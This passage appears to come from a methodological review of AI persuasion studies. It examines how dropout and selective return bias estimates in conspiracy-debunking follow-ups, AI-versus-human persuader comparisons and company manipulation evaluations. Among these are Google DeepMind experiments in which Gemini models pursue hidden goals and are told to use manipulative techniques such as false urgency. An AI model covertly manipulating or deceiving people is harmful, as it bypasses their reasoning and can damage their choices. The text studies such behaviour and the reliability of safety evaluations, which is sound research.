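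Although the return rates were almost equal, the conversation had immediately reduced belief by 9.13 points among people who returned and by only 4.63 points among those who did not. (The first figure matches the earlier complete-case result for the pets debate only by coincidence.) The average reduction across both groups was 7.45 points, so the immediate effect among those who returned was about a fifth larger than average. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = .135), but its confidence interval was wide, ranging from a reduction 10.4 points larger among those who returned to one 1.4 points smaller.

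In the Kirk experiment, 85.7 percent of believers in the debunking arm returned for the follow-up, compared with 81.6 percent in the comparison arms (p = .095). The immediate reduction in belief was 7.54 points among those who returned and 6.40 among those who did not.

The researchers ran the same test on four ratings in each experiment. Of the eight differences, only the one for belief in a cover-up of the Kirk assassination was significant (p = .022), and with eight tests that could easily be chance. However, in all eight, the effect was larger among those who returned. The ratings within each experiment are correlated, so this is weaker evidence than eight separate studies would provide, but it is a reason not to dismiss selective return just because most of the tests were not significant.

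Costello and colleagues used inverse-probability weighting to correct for dropout before the follow-up survey. They calculated the weights using the ratings people gave right after the conversation, so they could account for how much each person's opinion had changed. Researchers can't make this adjustment when those ratings are missing.

Weighting hardly changed the Trump results, with odds ratios of 0.55 and 0.49. It mattered more in the Kirk experiment. Without weighting, debunking appeared to reduce general conspiracy beliefs, such as the belief that a small unknown group controls world politics, by 3.33 points (p = .044). With weighting, the reduction was 2.34 points (p = .16). Other ways of predicting who would return gave reductions of 2.3 to 2.9 points, none significant. Debunking had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about the church attack, with or without weighting.

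The weighted Kirk estimate is consistent with debunking having no effect on general conspiracy beliefs, but also with a reduction of about 2.5 points. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a larger experiment that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024, found a reduction of 2.46 points in similar beliefs. If the true reduction were 2.5 points, a study the size of Kirk's would have detected it only about a third of the time.

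The Lee bounds on the reduction were 1.06 and 5.72 points. With sampling error included, the range ran from a reduction of 9.66 points to an increase of 3.01. These bounds assume monotonicity, which is doubtful because someone who resented the model's arguments might have returned for the follow-up only if assigned the comparison task. Worst-case bounds, which don't require monotonicity, would be about 33 points apart.

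The researchers could not use carry-forward imputation for these outcomes because they had not asked the follow-up questions in the first session. They could have asked about general conspiracy beliefs then, though not about an attack that had yet to happen. Asking about those beliefs would also have made the estimate more precise.

### The persistence analysis

Lin and colleagues contacted participants in their US election experiment again more than a month later, and 84 percent returned. When the researchers compared the pro-Harris and pro-Trump arms, the remaining difference in candidate preference was 26 percent of the original effect and not distinguishable from zero. Their preregistered analysis asked a different question: if someone's preference moved during the conversation, how much of that movement was still there at follow-up? To answer it, they fitted this regression:

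later opinion − first opinion = b₀ + b₁ × (opinion straight after − first opinion) + b₂ × first opinion

The slope b₁ is the share of the immediate change that remains at follow-up. Lin and colleagues estimated it at 0.34, with a 95 percent interval from 0.23 to 0.44. So if two people began with the same preference and one moved 10 points further than the other during the conversation, the gap between them had shrunk to 3.4 points, on average, by the follow-up.

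They preferred the persistence slope to comparing the arms at follow-up mainly because it is more likely to detect a lasting effect. The immediate effect was only about 3 points, so if a third of it lasted, the arms would differ by about 1 point, which is hard to detect. They simulated 400 combinations of sample size, effect size, persistence and random variation. The persistence slope gave a significant result in 85 percent of them, compared with 41 percent for comparing the arms at follow-up. They also wanted to exclude "sleeper effects", which appear only at follow-up and so are not remnants of an immediate change.

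The slope is not a causal effect of assignment, because the arm does not appear in the equation. Random assignment makes the two arms comparable, but not people who moved a long way and people who barely moved. Someone who shifted towards Harris during the conversation may already have been drifting that way and might have reached the same view without it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational but argue that confounding is unlikely, because a confounder would have to affect the second and third ratings but not the first, which participants gave only about eight minutes before the second.

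A careless answer before the conversation can make an unchanged opinion look like lasting persuasion. If someone whose settled opinion is 50 clicks 40 by mistake, then answers 50 both right after the conversation and a month later, the data show a 10-point change that lasted completely. Including the first answer in the regression removes only part of this problem.

For example, suppose settled opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points and each rating contains random error with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose the conversation shifts opinions by amounts with a standard deviation of 10, and these shifts disappear completely within a month. The slope would still be about 0.16. The simulations by Lin and colleagues could not show this because they treated the first two ratings as free of error.

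Costello and colleagues applied the same method to the Kirk experiment, using later beliefs about other conspiracies as the outcome. They estimated that 12 percent of the immediate change was still visible in beliefs about the church attack and 19 percent in general conspiracy beliefs. The slope for the church attack was 0.10 in the debunking arm and 0.26 in the comparison arms, where no model had argued against the conspiracy theory, but the difference was not significant. For general beliefs, the slope was about 0.2 in both. The researchers interpret these slopes to mean that belief changes last to some extent whatever causes them, though they call the persistence results only suggestive. But careless first answers would also produce a positive slope in the comparison arms.

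Both teams also tested how much the missing people could affect the results by assuming that everyone who skipped the follow-up survey had returned to their original opinion. The Kirk slopes barely changed, falling from 0.117 to 0.113 and from 0.194 to 0.179. In the election experiment, the slope for candidate preference fell from 0.34 to 0.25.

If the 16 percent of people who did not return had changed as much as everyone else, the slope should have fallen by about 16 percent, but it fell by 26 percent. For the four other outcomes, which covered how likely people were to vote and whom they would choose, it fell by 26 to 39 percent. The people who did not return therefore probably accounted for more than their share of the immediate change. They may have been easier to persuade, or they may have answered more erratically.

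### Return rates and durability across studies

| Study | Time to follow-up | Returned | Later result | Check for selective return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, Trump | About two months | 58.7% debunking; 58.1% comparison | Odds of two conspiracy beliefs about half as high | Immediate effects by return status; weighting |
| Costello and colleagues, Kirk | About one month | 85.7% debunking; 81.6% comparison | General conspiracy beliefs 3.3 points lower, or 2.3 with weighting | The same, plus Lee bounds |
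| Lin and colleagues, US election | Over one month | 84% | Slope of 0.34, or 0.25 if missing people returned to their first opinion | Return rates and earlier traits by arm |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, first experiment | One month | Not given with the estimates | 36% and 42% of the effect remained | Both effects measured in the same people |
| Walter, first experiment | 29 days on average | 70.1% | Effect still significant | Immediate effect in returners and in the full sample |

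The percentages in the fourth column do not all measure the same thing. Hackenburg and colleagues compared people assigned to persuasion with a control group, both immediately after the conversation and at follow-up. In one set of conversations with GPT-4o, the effect fell from 8.80 to 3.17 points, and in another from 8.99 to 3.75. Unlike the persistence slope, these estimates use random assignment, so a careless first answer does not bias them. The researchers included only people who had answered both surveys, which avoids comparing a later effect among the easily persuaded with an immediate effect among everyone. This restriction does not prevent bias if people whose new opinions had lasted were more likely to return.

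The same experiment found that conversation lost most of its advantage over a written message. Immediately afterwards, a 200-word message from GPT-4o had an effect of 6.05 points, compared with 8.80 for the conversation. A month later, the effects were 3.00 points for the message and 3.17 for the conversation. The gap could have narrowed partly because of who returned for the follow-up, for example if those who returned from the message group were mainly people the message had persuaded.

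Lin and colleagues found no evidence that return rates differed between the two arms. Among those who returned, the arms were similar on more than 20 traits measured before the conversation, with small imbalances in gender and ethnicity. These checks make it less likely that the arms lost different kinds of people, but neither shows whether people who had changed their minds were more likely to return. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had already assumed in their 2024 study that everyone who stayed away went back to their first opinion. This assumption is a useful stress test of how long an effect lasts, but it does not show who stayed away.

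*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested selective return more directly. In its first experiment, 811 Americans talked with GPT-4o about US support for Ukraine. The model tried to move one group towards the middle of a seven-point scale, and discussed the subject with the other group without trying to change their opinion. The persuasive model moved people 0.39 points closer to the middle than the neutral one did, and the effect was still significant a month later.

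Walter then compared the immediate effect among people who later returned with the effect in the full sample. The two were nearly identical, and Walter concluded that selective return had not biased the result. This comparison understates any difference between returners and non-returners, because returners made up 70 percent of the full sample. Their gap from the full sample is only about 30 percent as large as their gap from non-returners. In the Trump experiment, for example, returners differed from the full sample by 1.7 points but from non-returners by 4.5.

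Walter sent the follow-up invitation from a different Prolific account and gave the survey a new design and extra questions on other subjects. This disguise was meant to keep participants from giving the answers they thought the original researcher wanted. It probably also reduced selective return, since people who had disliked arguing with the chatbot could not easily tell that the new survey was connected to that conversation.

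## Comparisons between AI and human persuaders

Some experiments compare AI persuaders with human persuaders as well as with a non-persuasive control chat. The control chat runs on the same software as the AI persuader, so both are available whenever a participant arrives. A human persuader has to be online at the same time as the participant, free to talk, and willing to stay until the end. If any of these conditions fails, the human arm loses a target (the person whose opinion the researchers measure) for a reason that cannot arise in the AI arm.

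### What a live partner adds

People assigned to a human partner first have to wait for one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss five reasoning questions with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. In their fourth experiment, the adviser was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-5. If the computer couldn't find someone a human partner within three minutes, it moved them to the AI arm. These people made up 66 of the 141 participants whom GPT-5 advised.

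Designs with several rounds give partners more chances to drop out. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) planned five rounds in which a human or OpenAI's o3 model tried to steer someone towards one of three policy proposals. In their second experiment, matchmaking problems and dropout cut the average to 2.7 rounds, and the researchers excluded 47 unfinished games.

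Once the conversation starts, humans reply slowly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in less than a second. At that pace, a target waits about eight minutes for five replies from a debater. Researchers can reduce this difference by slowing the AI down. Jones and colleagues delayed GPT-5's messages by a tenth of a second per character, which made the typical gap between messages 30 seconds, compared with 32 for human advisers.

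The human persuader may also quit, even when the target is willing to continue. If persuaders quit at random, the study only loses data. But they probably give up sooner on targets who are hostile or silent, whereas a chatbot keeps replying, so the human arm loses the hardest targets.

### Which way the bias runs

In a hypothetical example, half of all targets can be persuaded. AI moves that half 16 points and a human moves it 10, while the other half doesn't move in either arm. The true average effects are 8 and 5 points, so AI's advantage is 3 points.

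Now suppose that nobody leaves the AI arm, but a fifth of the unmovable people leave the human arm because they are tired of waiting for unconvincing arguments. Of every 100 people in the human arm, 90 remain, and their average movement is 500 ÷ 90, or 5.6 points. AI's advantage appears to be 2.4 points. A study underestimates AI's advantage when people unmoved by a human leave more often than people unmoved by an AI.

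The bias reverses if the human arm loses people who are easy to persuade but impatient. If a fifth of the movable people leave instead, the average in the human arm falls to 400 ÷ 90, or 4.4 points, and AI's advantage appears to be 3.6 points. Readers therefore can't tell the direction of the error just from knowing that the human arm lost more people.

The loss of people who initially disagree is especially hard to interpret. They seem likely to leave an argument, and without them the human arm's average final opinion rises. But in the British experiments of 2025, people who initially disagreed changed their opinions more than other participants, so losing them could reduce the average change. Adjusting for initial opinions removes much of this problem.

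### Assigning people before or after the wait

Researchers can keep people who quit while waiting for an opponent out of the comparison by assigning participants to arms after the wait. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did this with 900 Americans in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). Every five minutes, the computer took everyone who had finished an opening survey, randomly assigned them to debate GPT-4 or another participant, and matched them with an opponent. Anyone who quit before then had not yet been assigned to an arm. The debates allowed four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions, so a slow human opponent could not make a debate longer.

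In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, politics and other personal details. Participants who debated GPT-4 with these details had 81.2 percent higher odds of ending in greater agreement with their opponent than those who debated a human without them (95 percent interval 26.0 to 160.7). When GPT-4 lacked the details, the odds were 21.9 percent higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that finding in *Author Correction* after a corrected calculation raised the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07.

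These results cover only completed debates. A debate between two humans is left unfinished if either person quits, so if 5 percent of participants quit at random, almost 10 percent of the human debates would be unfinished, compared with 5 percent of the GPT-4 debates. The final dataset has exactly 50 debates in each of 12 conditions (two kinds of opponent, with or without personal details, on three groups of topics). Recruiting until every condition is full makes the totals equal, but the dataset still leaves out the people who quit.

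A working paper from the same project, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), reported 820 participants. The researchers were still collecting 40 debates between humans in which one side had personal details about the other. The final total was 900, an increase of exactly the 80 people those debates required. The last participants therefore seem to have been placed in that one condition instead of being assigned at random among all of them. That condition is not part of the main comparison between GPT-4 and ordinary human opponents.

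The working paper also describes an exclusion after assignment, in which the researchers read every debate and discarded those where a participant had clearly used AI or copied text. This was reasonable, since an AI-assisted opponent would defeat the purpose of a human arm. But a debate between humans has two people who might cheat rather than one, so the rule probably removed more human debates than GPT-4 debates, and the people left in the two arms may differ.

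Jones and colleagues assigned people to the human arm (with 70 percent probability) or the AI arm before they waited for a partner, which made the arms harder to compare. Across all conversations, targets ended up with the adviser's answer 83 percent of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65 percent when it was human. The difference remained clearly significant when the researchers excluded the 66 people who had moved to the AI arm. Excluding them restores the original AI arm, but the human arm still lacks everyone who could not find a partner. The resulting bias is probably small, because finding a partner depends largely on who else happens to be online.

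Of the 386 people whose data the researchers kept, only 75 (19 percent) had started in the AI arm. The planned share was 30 percent, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The AI arm could have lost a larger share of its participants, or the assignment procedure could have changed during the study.

In the first conversation, when adviser and target disagreed, GPT-5 succeeded 83 percent of the time and humans 50 percent. Later dropout could still bias these figures, because the researchers analysed only people who completed the whole study. Anyone who left after a frustrating third conversation is missing from the results of the first conversation too.

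*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with paid human persuaders in a live quiz. The AI was better at persuading people of both true and false answers. The main outcome was compliance, which meant giving the answer the persuader had argued for. Compliance with human persuaders could only be measured among quiz takers who found a partner. For a fair comparison, the AI arm should consist of people who would also have found a human partner and stayed with them.

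### AI against expert persuaders

Early comparisons mostly used ordinary online workers as the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues also recruited people chosen for their skill. Their four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 targets. The first three measured opinions on ten British policy issues, and the fourth measured donations. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Targets were not told whether their partner was human.

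The table shows each group's effect on opinion relative to a non-political AI chat, and how many points further AI moved people.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect | AI's advantage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
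| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 hours of paid preparation; 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

To find the tournament winners, the researchers had 1,154 online workers compete over four rounds and invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment. They then measured the winners' persuasiveness in new conversations. Some people win a tournament partly by luck, so counting the winning conversations would have overstated their persuasiveness.

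The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions themselves, and the most persuasive could win £1,000. For the second experiment, they had a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed people's views, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Coaching raised their effect by an estimated 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

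Only 43 of the 56 debaters returned for coaching. If the weaker debaters were the ones who didn't return, comparing the group's average before and after would overstate the benefit of coaching. The measured improvement was already small, so the actual benefit would be even smaller.

The second experiment also included an AI that wrote messages about as long as the debaters' and took about as long to send them. It was as persuasive as the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6), while the unrestricted AI did 4.2 points better than the slowed one. Speed and length therefore seem to account for much of AI's advantage. The slowed AI also makes people wait for replies but is always available and never quits, so comparing its dropout rate with the debaters' would help separate the effect of slow replies from the effect of unreliable partners.

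In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising company competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, for which the company had already raised £824,297. Each target could donate any part of a £1 bonus. AI's advantage was 10.8 pence per person in one version of the paper and 14.7 pence in the November 2026 revision, in which AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect an effect on donations.

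These human persuaders were selected for skill, but not necessarily at persuading strangers by text, since canvassers normally speak to people. The software stopped everyone from pasting text and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human arm but may have slowed people who would normally paste in prepared answers.

### Attrition in the expert experiments

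Hackenburg and colleagues counted attrition among people already matched with a partner. The share with no final outcome was 5.0, 4.3, 4.9 and 3.5 percent in the first through fourth experiments. The rates differed between arms in the first two experiments (p = .023 and p < .001), where the AI and control arms lost fewer people. They did not differ significantly in the third (p = .99) or fourth (p = .53).

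These rates exclude everyone who never found a partner or dropped out before the conversation began. The computer assigned people to a study arm when they arrived, and those assigned to a human were matched less often because a human partner had to be free. The researchers report that this did not change who was analysed, and that neither the failed matches nor the longer wait altered AI's advantage.

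They also excluded people who failed an engagement test graded by GPT-4. If the test used the conversation itself, it could have biased the comparison, because a target's effort depends partly on how interesting and quick the partner is.

The Lee bounds on the main differences between AI and humans were all above zero. A few percent of unequal attrition has little effect on these bounds. Suppose, for example, that the debaters' arm lost 7 percent of its targets and the AI arm lost 3 percent. The method would then trim 4.1 percent of the AI arm. If final opinions in that arm averaged 60, and everyone trimmed had given the maximum score of 100, the average would fall by 1.7 points. AI's advantage over the debaters would shrink from 4.6 points to 2.9.

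The bounds assume that, in this case, anyone who would finish a conversation with a human would also finish one with an AI. That is plausible for people who leave because they hate waiting, but less so for people who dislike 300-word replies or don't want to talk to a machine. Targets can often recognise an AI even if nobody tells them. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, 94 percent of those who talked with GPT-5 correctly identified their adviser as an AI.

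Even without that assumption, dropout is an unlikely explanation for AI's advantage. Suppose the debaters' arm had lost 10 percent of its targets and the AI arm none. To cancel a 4.6-point advantage, the missing people would have had to move 46 points further than those who stayed, which is far more than the debaters' average effect of 8.3 points. Failed matches could matter more if they were common. If a third of the people assigned to a debater were never matched with one, those people would have had to move about 14 points further than the rest. That is still a large difference between groups distinguished mainly by whether a debater was free when they arrived.

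The donation advantage can remain positive even under worst-case bounds. If 3.5 percent of each arm is missing, it would fall from 10.8 pence to 6.9 at worst. With 5 percent missing from each arm, the advantage over the elite debaters could fall from 4.6 points to slightly below zero, so the opinion results depend on at least a weak assumption about the missing people.

### Attrition in the meta-analysis

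Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders, though results varied much more between studies than chance would explain. They recorded the AI model, topic, format, source of participants and several other features of each study, but not how many people each arm lost, so they could not test whether unequal attrition explained part of the variation.

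Seven of their 12 estimates come from studies in which people read a single message. The human-written messages already existed, so there was no live partner who might not show up. The other five come from interactive studies, including those by Salvi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. Averaging studies reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that several of them share. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the pooled difference of 0.02 (interval −0.05 to 0.09) is half a point. Selective quitting changed the estimate by slightly more than that in the invented example above.

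Differences in the models and how they were used could explain why this average is so much smaller than the advantage in the expert experiments, even without attrition. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 estimates were for models from the GPT-3 family. Hackenburg and colleagues tested much newer models, instructed them to use the most effective known strategy, and let them write several hundred words at a time.

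## Tests of manipulation and deception

Some AI companies run persuasion experiments on their own models to help decide whether a model is safe to release, so missing participants can affect release decisions as well as scientific estimates. These experiments usually test for manipulation or deception, which researchers define more narrowly than persuasion.

### Three kinds of influence

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what someone believes or does. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal and offers facts and reasons that people can weigh for themselves. Manipulation bypasses people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is a form of manipulation that deliberately causes a false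 belief.

Other definitions put more weight on secrecy. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines manipulation as covert influence in pursuit of a hidden goal. *Recital 29* of the EU's AI Act covers techniques that impair people's free choice without their noticing, or in ways they notice but cannot resist. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act bans such techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't ethically expose volunteers to such harm, so they study small or imaginary decisions.

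A change in someone's opinion doesn't show which kind of influence caused it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore separately measured how many people changed their beliefs or behaviour and how often the model used any of eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

### How the results affect a release

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its procedure for spotting dangerous abilities in new models. A model reaches the "critical capability level" for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably lead to severe harm.

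Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes a human experiment on manipulation. Some British participants from Prolific talked with a model that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both outperformed the flashcards on most measures and did not differ significantly from each other. The results were not close to the alert threshold, which Google sets below the critical level. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level for manipulation or any other risk, and that it was acceptable to release.

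Google reports that 610 people consented to take part and gives results for 421 who talked with AI and 189 who read flashcards. Those numbers add up to 610, so either nobody dropped out or Google counted only those who finished.

The comparison between the two models was also not very sensitive. If 421 people talked with each model and half of them started out opposed to its position, the test would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to about 64 percent in the share of those opponents who changed sides. It could easily have missed a smaller rise.

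Under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google assesses a model more closely when it reaches an alert threshold, with help from internal and external experts as needed. Google then prepares a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may update the threshold instead.

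According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) always requires developers to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must estimate each risk's likelihood and severity and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they must add safeguards and repeat the process until it is. A developer that bases part of this assessment on a human experiment needs to know how many participants dropped out of each arm.

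### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on a much larger sample of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They ran three experiments in each country. In the policy experiments, participants considered a proposal such as allowing the police to use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements.

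Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, or divided up the money. In both AI arms, the model had a hidden goal and the conversation lasted at least five turns. The model had instructions to use manipulative techniques in the explicit arm, and not to deceive anyone or make up information in the goal-only arm. The control group turned over cards that also argued for one side, so the results compare talking to an AI with one-sided reading. Most of the experiments discussed earlier used a harmless chat as the control.

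People who began on the opposite side from the model or cards counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. The others counted as strengthening their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end.

The researchers reported odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In the finance experiments, 327 people in the explicit arm changed sides and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. In the control group, 153 changed sides and 282 did not, for odds of 0.54. Dividing 1.87 by 0.54 gives an odds ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean the conversation worked no better than the cards.

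| Subject and outcome | Explicit arm | Goal-only arm |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| Policy: strengthened belief | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
| Policy: signed petition | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| Policy: donated from bonus | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance: changed sides | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
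| Finance: strengthened belief | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
| Finance: sought advice | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| Finance: invested bonus | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health: changed sides | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Health: strengthened belief | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Health: sought advice | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
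| Health: paid for a trial | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's messages in the explicit arm contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8 percent in the goal-only arm. Even so, the two arms differed significantly on only three of the twelve outcomes.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a Google DeepMind article about the study, describes the AI as least effective on health. That ranking depends heavily on how persuasive the cards were. In the explicit arm, 59 percent of eligible people strengthened their belief in the health experiments, 56 percent in policy and 49 percent in finance, the reverse of the order by odds ratio. Among people who read the cards, the shares were 58, 47 and 17 percent, respectively. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the health cards, which they presented as reviews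 from focus groups, were unusually effective.

### What the study leaves out

Akbulut and colleagues recruited participants through unnamed "crowd-working platforms". They do not report how many people they assigned to each arm, how many dropped out or whether they excluded anyone. Exactly 10,101 people have a recorded behavioural outcome, which matches the headline figure, so that figure appears to count only those who finished the tasks.

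Without the number of participants assigned, readers can't calculate retention, Lee bounds or worst-case bounds. They also can't tell whether the five-turn minimum drove away people who disliked arguing with the model. Participants rated the model as more repetitive and less helpful in the health experiments than in those on other topics, which might have made people quit. But only people who reached the end gave ratings.

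This information would help explain the uneven group sizes in the finance experiments. The researchers assigned about a third of participants to each arm, but the final data include 1,144 people in the explicit arm, 1,145 in the goal-only arm and only 1,020 in the control group. If each person had an equal chance of being assigned to each arm, group sizes at least this uneven would arise by chance about once in a hundred experiments. The control group may have lost more people, or the assignment may not have been exactly equal.

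This imbalance alone could not explain the finance result. Each AI arm has about 68 more people who started on the opposite side than the control group does. If 68 such people were missing from the control group, and all of them would have changed sides after reading the cards, the odds ratio for the explicit arm would fall from 3.44 to 2.4, which is still a large effect. This calculation leaves out any losses the arms had in common.

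The published tables also allow a rough check on who stayed. If people who disagreed with the model often quit, they should make up a smaller share of the AI arms than of the control group. In the policy experiments, people who started on the opposite side made up 45 percent of the explicit arm, 43 percent of the goal-only arm and 45 percent of the control group. The gaps in finance and health were also small, at most about 3 points. The arms therefore probably lost roughly similar numbers of people who initially disagreed. The arms could still have lost people who were harder to persuade, whichever side those people started on.

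### How dropout changes an odds ratio

Suppose an experiment has 300 people in each arm, all of whom initially oppose the model's position. In the control arm, 60 people (20 percent) change sides and 240 don't. In the AI arm, 90 people (30 percent) change sides and 210 don't. The odds ratio is (90 ÷ 210) ÷ (60 ÷ 240), or 1.71.

Now suppose that 30 of the 210 people the AI failed to persuade quit before giving a final opinion. The recorded odds in the AI arm are 90 ÷ 180, and the odds ratio becomes 2.0. The AI persuaded no one else, but the dropout alone would trigger an alert if a company had set its threshold at 1.9. Dropout can also hide a danger. If the people who quit were 20 of the 90 who changed sides, perhaps because the conversation upset them, the odds ratio would fall to 1.33.

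A short formula covers all of these cases:

recorded odds ratio = true odds ratio × (R in the AI arm ÷ R in the control arm)

R is the retention rate among people who changed sides divided by the retention rate among people who didn't. In the first case, everyone who changed sides stayed in the study, as did 180 of the 210 who didn't change sides, so R is 1 ÷ 0.857, or 1.17. Nobody left the control group, so its R is 1. Multiplying 1.71 by 1.17 gives 2.0.

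The formula also shows that dropout doesn't change the odds ratio when R is the same in both arms. If one in seven of the people who didn't change sides had quit in each arm, R would be 1.17 in both and the odds ratio would still be 1.71. The difference in percentages, however, would rise from 10 points to 10.8.

By the same formula, DeepMind's health result is more vulnerable to dropout than its policy result. Dropout could explain the whole odds ratio of 2.10 for changing sides on policy only if 52 percent of the people the AI failed to persuade had quit and no one else had. For the health ratio of 1.42, 30 percent would be enough. If about 10 percent had quit, the lower end of the health interval would fall to 1, and the result would no longer be statistically significant. A loss of that size is plausible, since 12 to 14 percent of participants dropped out of the conversations about election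 fraud that Hopkins and colleagues studied.

### Behaviour that follows from opinion

After giving their final opinion, participants had two chances to act on it. Those in the policy experiments could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to an advocacy group the researchers had invented. The petition and the group always matched the participant's final position, and the action counted as a success only if the model or cards had also argued for that position.

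Persuading more people to change sides therefore raises the number of successful signatures even if the conversation makes nobody more willing to act. In the explicit arm, 40.3 percent of people signed a petition for the model's side, while 33.6 percent of the control group signed one for the side their cards supported, a gap of 6.7 points. If everyone who started neutral or on the assigned side stayed there, about 77 percent of the explicit arm ended on the model's side, compared with 69 percent of the control group on the cards' side. If people on the assigned side had also been equally willing to sign in both arms, changes of opinion alone would have produced a gap of about 4 points.

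This means that the petition result is partly a second measurement of the same change in opinion, and any bias from selective dropout affects both measurements. It doesn't make the petition result wrong, since an AI that gets a signature by changing someone's mind has still affected their behaviour.

The behavioural outcomes in finance and health have a different problem, because participants could meet them without following the model's advice. In the finance experiments, the study's definitions count it as a success if someone invested a small bonus in whatever mix of funds they had chosen, or asked to discuss it with an adviser. Participants in the health experiments could likewise pay for a trial of whichever supplement they preferred. In the explicit arm of the finance experiments, 62 percent invested some of the bonus, compared with 52 percent of the control group, but the conversation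 may just have made people more confident in their own choice.

### Differences between countries

The researchers compared India with the UK and the US on each outcome in each subject area, and 22 of the 24 tests found a significant difference. The UK and the US differed less often. The p-values in the appendix show no significant difference between them in seven of 12 tests, although the main text gives the count as nine of 14. Participants in India were more likely to commit to an action or spend money in the health and policy experiments, though they were less likely to strengthen their beliefs.

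These tests pooled the AI arms with the control group. They show that people in India changed their minds, signed petitions and spent money at different rates from those in other countries, but not that AI had a larger or smaller effect on them. If Indian participants were more willing to donate regardless of whether they had talked with a model or read cards, the test would show a difference between countries even if AI's effect was identical everywhere. A test of whether AI's effect varies would have to compare odds ratios between countries.

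The experiments also used different policies and amounts of money in each country, and separate teams helped collect the data in India. The recruitment platforms may have attracted different people. Dropout may have differed too, but the researchers don't report it by country, so readers can't rule this out. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings from one country may not apply in another, which is a sensible caution even if the cause of these differences is unclear.

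### Assistants with a hidden agenda

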